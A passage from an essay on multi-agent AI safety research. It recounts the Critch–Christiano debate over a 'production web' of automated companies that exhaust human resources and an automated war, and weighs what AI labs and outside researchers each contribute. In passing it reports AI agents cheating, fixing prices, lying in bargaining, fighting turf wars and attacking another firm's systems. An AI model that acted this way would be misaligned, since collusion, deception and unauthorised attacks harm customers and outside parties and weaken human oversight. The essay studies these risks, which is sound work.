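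The theoretical nature of the research can't be the whole explanation either. The fishing games of 2024 were experiments on commercial models, with reusable software and no special connection to suffering, yet most of the published follow-ups came from universities. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which had seven authors at DeepMind, had already presented the subject in 2020 as a way to improve everybody's welfare.

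### Would aligned agents cooperate anyway?

A lab might also have neglected the subject for a better reason. If capable agents that faithfully serve their principals will work out how to cooperate, solving alignment for one agent solves most of the problem for many. In March 2021, Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* started a long argument about this. His main opponent was Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the standard method of training models on human preferences.

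In Critch's main story, the "production web", companies adopt AI software that manages their staff, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other faster than banks and regulators can follow. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, but boards gradually lose track of whether their companies still serve anyone. In the end, the companies use up the water, farmland and oxygen that people need to live.

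Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competition drives events in every version. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. It hardly matters who leads, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. He concludes that fixing one AI system or company at a time may not prevent such a disaster, because others will take over its role.

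Christiano and two other commenters, Vanessa Kosoy and Carl Shulman, thought the story needed a failure of ordinary alignment. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. An aligned company would not ruin its owners. The shareholders in the story end up with nothing, so the systems running their companies must have stopped serving them. Research on single systems already addresses that failure.
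2. Aligned, capable systems would see a disaster coming and warn people. A company's AI chief executive would tell the board, and AI advisers would tell governments. The few most powerful states could then impose limits, much as they have avoided nuclear war.
3. Competition would not force people to give up what they value, because keeping it costs little.
4. People can leave the remaining problems of cooperation to aligned AI. Even an uncooperative system could design a cooperative one, and it would have a reason to do so if there were some chance that others would do the same.

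If these premises are true, an extra researcher does more good by working on alignment between one system and one principal than on cooperation among many.

Critch responds to the first premise by arguing that alignment comes in degrees. A board might meet its AI chief executive regularly to correct it, then find that the meetings slow the company down. The system warns that fewer meetings will make its decisions worse, but the board cuts them anyway because rivals are doing the same. Each board would prefer that everyone kept the meetings. Small imperfections also add up. If a system does what its owner wants in 99.99% of decisions, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting a million decisions right in a row is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

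Christiano answered that a system that pleases its owner day to day while drifting from what the owner really wants is a standard example of misalignment. The dispute is partly about what "misalignment" means. The practical question is whether it would be easier to build a system that keeps doing what its owner really wants without frequent checks, or to relieve the pressure that makes boards give up those checks.

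Another participant challenged the second premise with a version of Critch's other story, about an automated war. Suppose two governments let AI systems make military decisions, and both systems are loyal but bad at bargaining. The systems recommend committing to instant retaliation, which they sincerely believe is the safest course, and a false alarm then starts a war too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems so bad at predicting the danger. The reply was that leaders might trust the systems because they did well at other things, and that research on cooperation could supply the tests needed to find out whether that trust was justified.

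Christiano supported the third premise with a calculation. He estimated that if people save 99% of their income on average and one owner saves 95%, the owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller if wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, since the owner then keeps 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69%, of the original share. Critch replied that ruthless companies could gain in other ways. Owners who want influence may find it easiest to invest in those companies or copy them, which makes the companies stronger. Christiano didn't see why companies competing for profit would cooperate well enough to overwhelm everyone else.

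The fourth premise has a timing problem because it requires aligned and highly capable systems to exist before cooperation fails badly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's worry about irreversible early commitments applies here, since a later system can't undo a bargain that an earlier system made unbreakable. Shulman thought the most important coordination problems would arise even earlier, among the people developing AI.

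Critch also replied that, even if all four premises are nearly true, an extra researcher might add more by working on bargaining among companies than on alignment. Technology companies already have a strong reason to make their systems do what they want, so they will pay for much of that research themselves, but no company has an equally strong reason to solve bargaining among companies. Christiano objected that in Critch's own story the companies try to align their systems and fail.

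Christiano's argument about the production web was the stronger one, because the story doesn't fully explain how AI systems that faithfully serve their owners would come to starve them. But his argument is about preventing human extinction, so it gives labs much less reason to ignore smaller harms. When faithful agents fix prices, their cooperation harms customers. Faithful agents can also fail to reach a deal because each would gain by lying.

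Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI's agents were already looking for ways to cheat before they met, which fits Christiano's view that the trouble starts with badly aligned individual agents. Claude models that behaved about equally well on their own differed in how often they made peace, which suggests that testing models one at a time misses something. No current model is reliably aligned, so no experiment has yet shown what reliably aligned agents would do.

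There is also little sign that the labs relied on this argument. Shah and colleagues say structural risks are hard for a developer to address, and don't claim that aligned systems will resolve them. During the exchange, Critch predicted, roughly correctly, that researchers concerned with human survival would neglect the subject for at least another three to five years.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

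The order of events suggests that products first prompted the research. Anthropic's first results for a team of agents and its report of the conflict among its mathematics agents came before the attack on Hugging Face. In its August study, Anthropic says it did the work because agents are spreading into shared code and markets, and it expects that interactions between agents could outnumber those involving people. It also says that behaviour seen in real use inspired the turf-war experiment.

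The accident was the most important factor for OpenAI. Its security staff had dismissed an earlier warning sign, and the company published its detailed account only after the agents had attacked another firm. DeepMind was helping to fund outside research before the attack.

Outside research influenced the labs too, but citations are a poor guide to how much. Shah and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Critch and David Krueger for the idea of aligning many AI systems with many people, in a footnote explaining that most such failures count as structural. The text of Anthropic's August study names no earlier research on AI agents, although it may link to some. Its pricing game comes from economics and its hidden-fact task from psychology.

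Some of the conclusions in Anthropic's 2026 study are strikingly similar to those of earlier research. Critch argued in 2021 that avoiding dangerous group processes is a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules so that self-interested parties produce a good result. Anthropic ends its study by calling for work on interaction and mechanism design. It also wants agents to have something like the reputations and courts that help people trust each other, which resembles the part of the 2020 cooperative AI paper about institutions. Anthropic might have reached these ideas independently, since watching agents fight over a server could lead anyone to think about rules.

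Anthropic's use of the Arena is clearer evidence of outside influence. Most plausibly, the labs took up the subject because products made it relevant, incidents made it urgent and outsiders had some tools ready.

### What outsiders do better, and what they lack

Researchers outside the labs have a clear advantage in theoretical work. Oesterheld and Conitzer did not need a large model to define safe Pareto improvements, and economists had worked out when a cartel can last long before GPT-4 existed. Such work may take years to become useful, which suits a university better than a company with a release deadline. Delaney and colleagues warned in 2024 that multi-agent safety might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists and universities.

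Outsiders can also compare companies more easily than labs can. The study of agents that approve each other's work, for example, covered models from several companies. A lab could pay for access to the same models, but it would have an obvious interest in the ranking, and rivals might not trust its results.

The independence of testers and investigators depends partly on who pays them and who controls their access. Delaney and colleagues point out that AI companies may prefer safety tests that are easy to pass, and that a paid tester may be lenient with its client, as some financial auditors have been. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were unpaid but still relied on OpenAI for access.

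Outsiders lack, above all, control over training. Fish and colleagues couldn't trace GPT-4's avoidance of price wars to its training, and even the labs have only suggested causes for their own agents' misconduct. Testing a suspected cause requires two versions of a model that differ only in that cause. For a frontier model, only the lab that made it can realistically train both versions.

Outsiders also can't see most of what deployed agents do. Without Anthropic's records, nobody outside the company would have known about the conflicts that led to the turf-war experiment. Outsiders often have only enough money for a handful of trials per model, whereas Anthropic could afford 120.

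Given these strengths, outside researchers could design the tests, choose partners from several companies and publish the results. Labs could supply early access, computing time and records of failures, and train the paired models needed to find causes. The Arena already works partly this way, since an outside company designed it and agents from rival labs compete in it.
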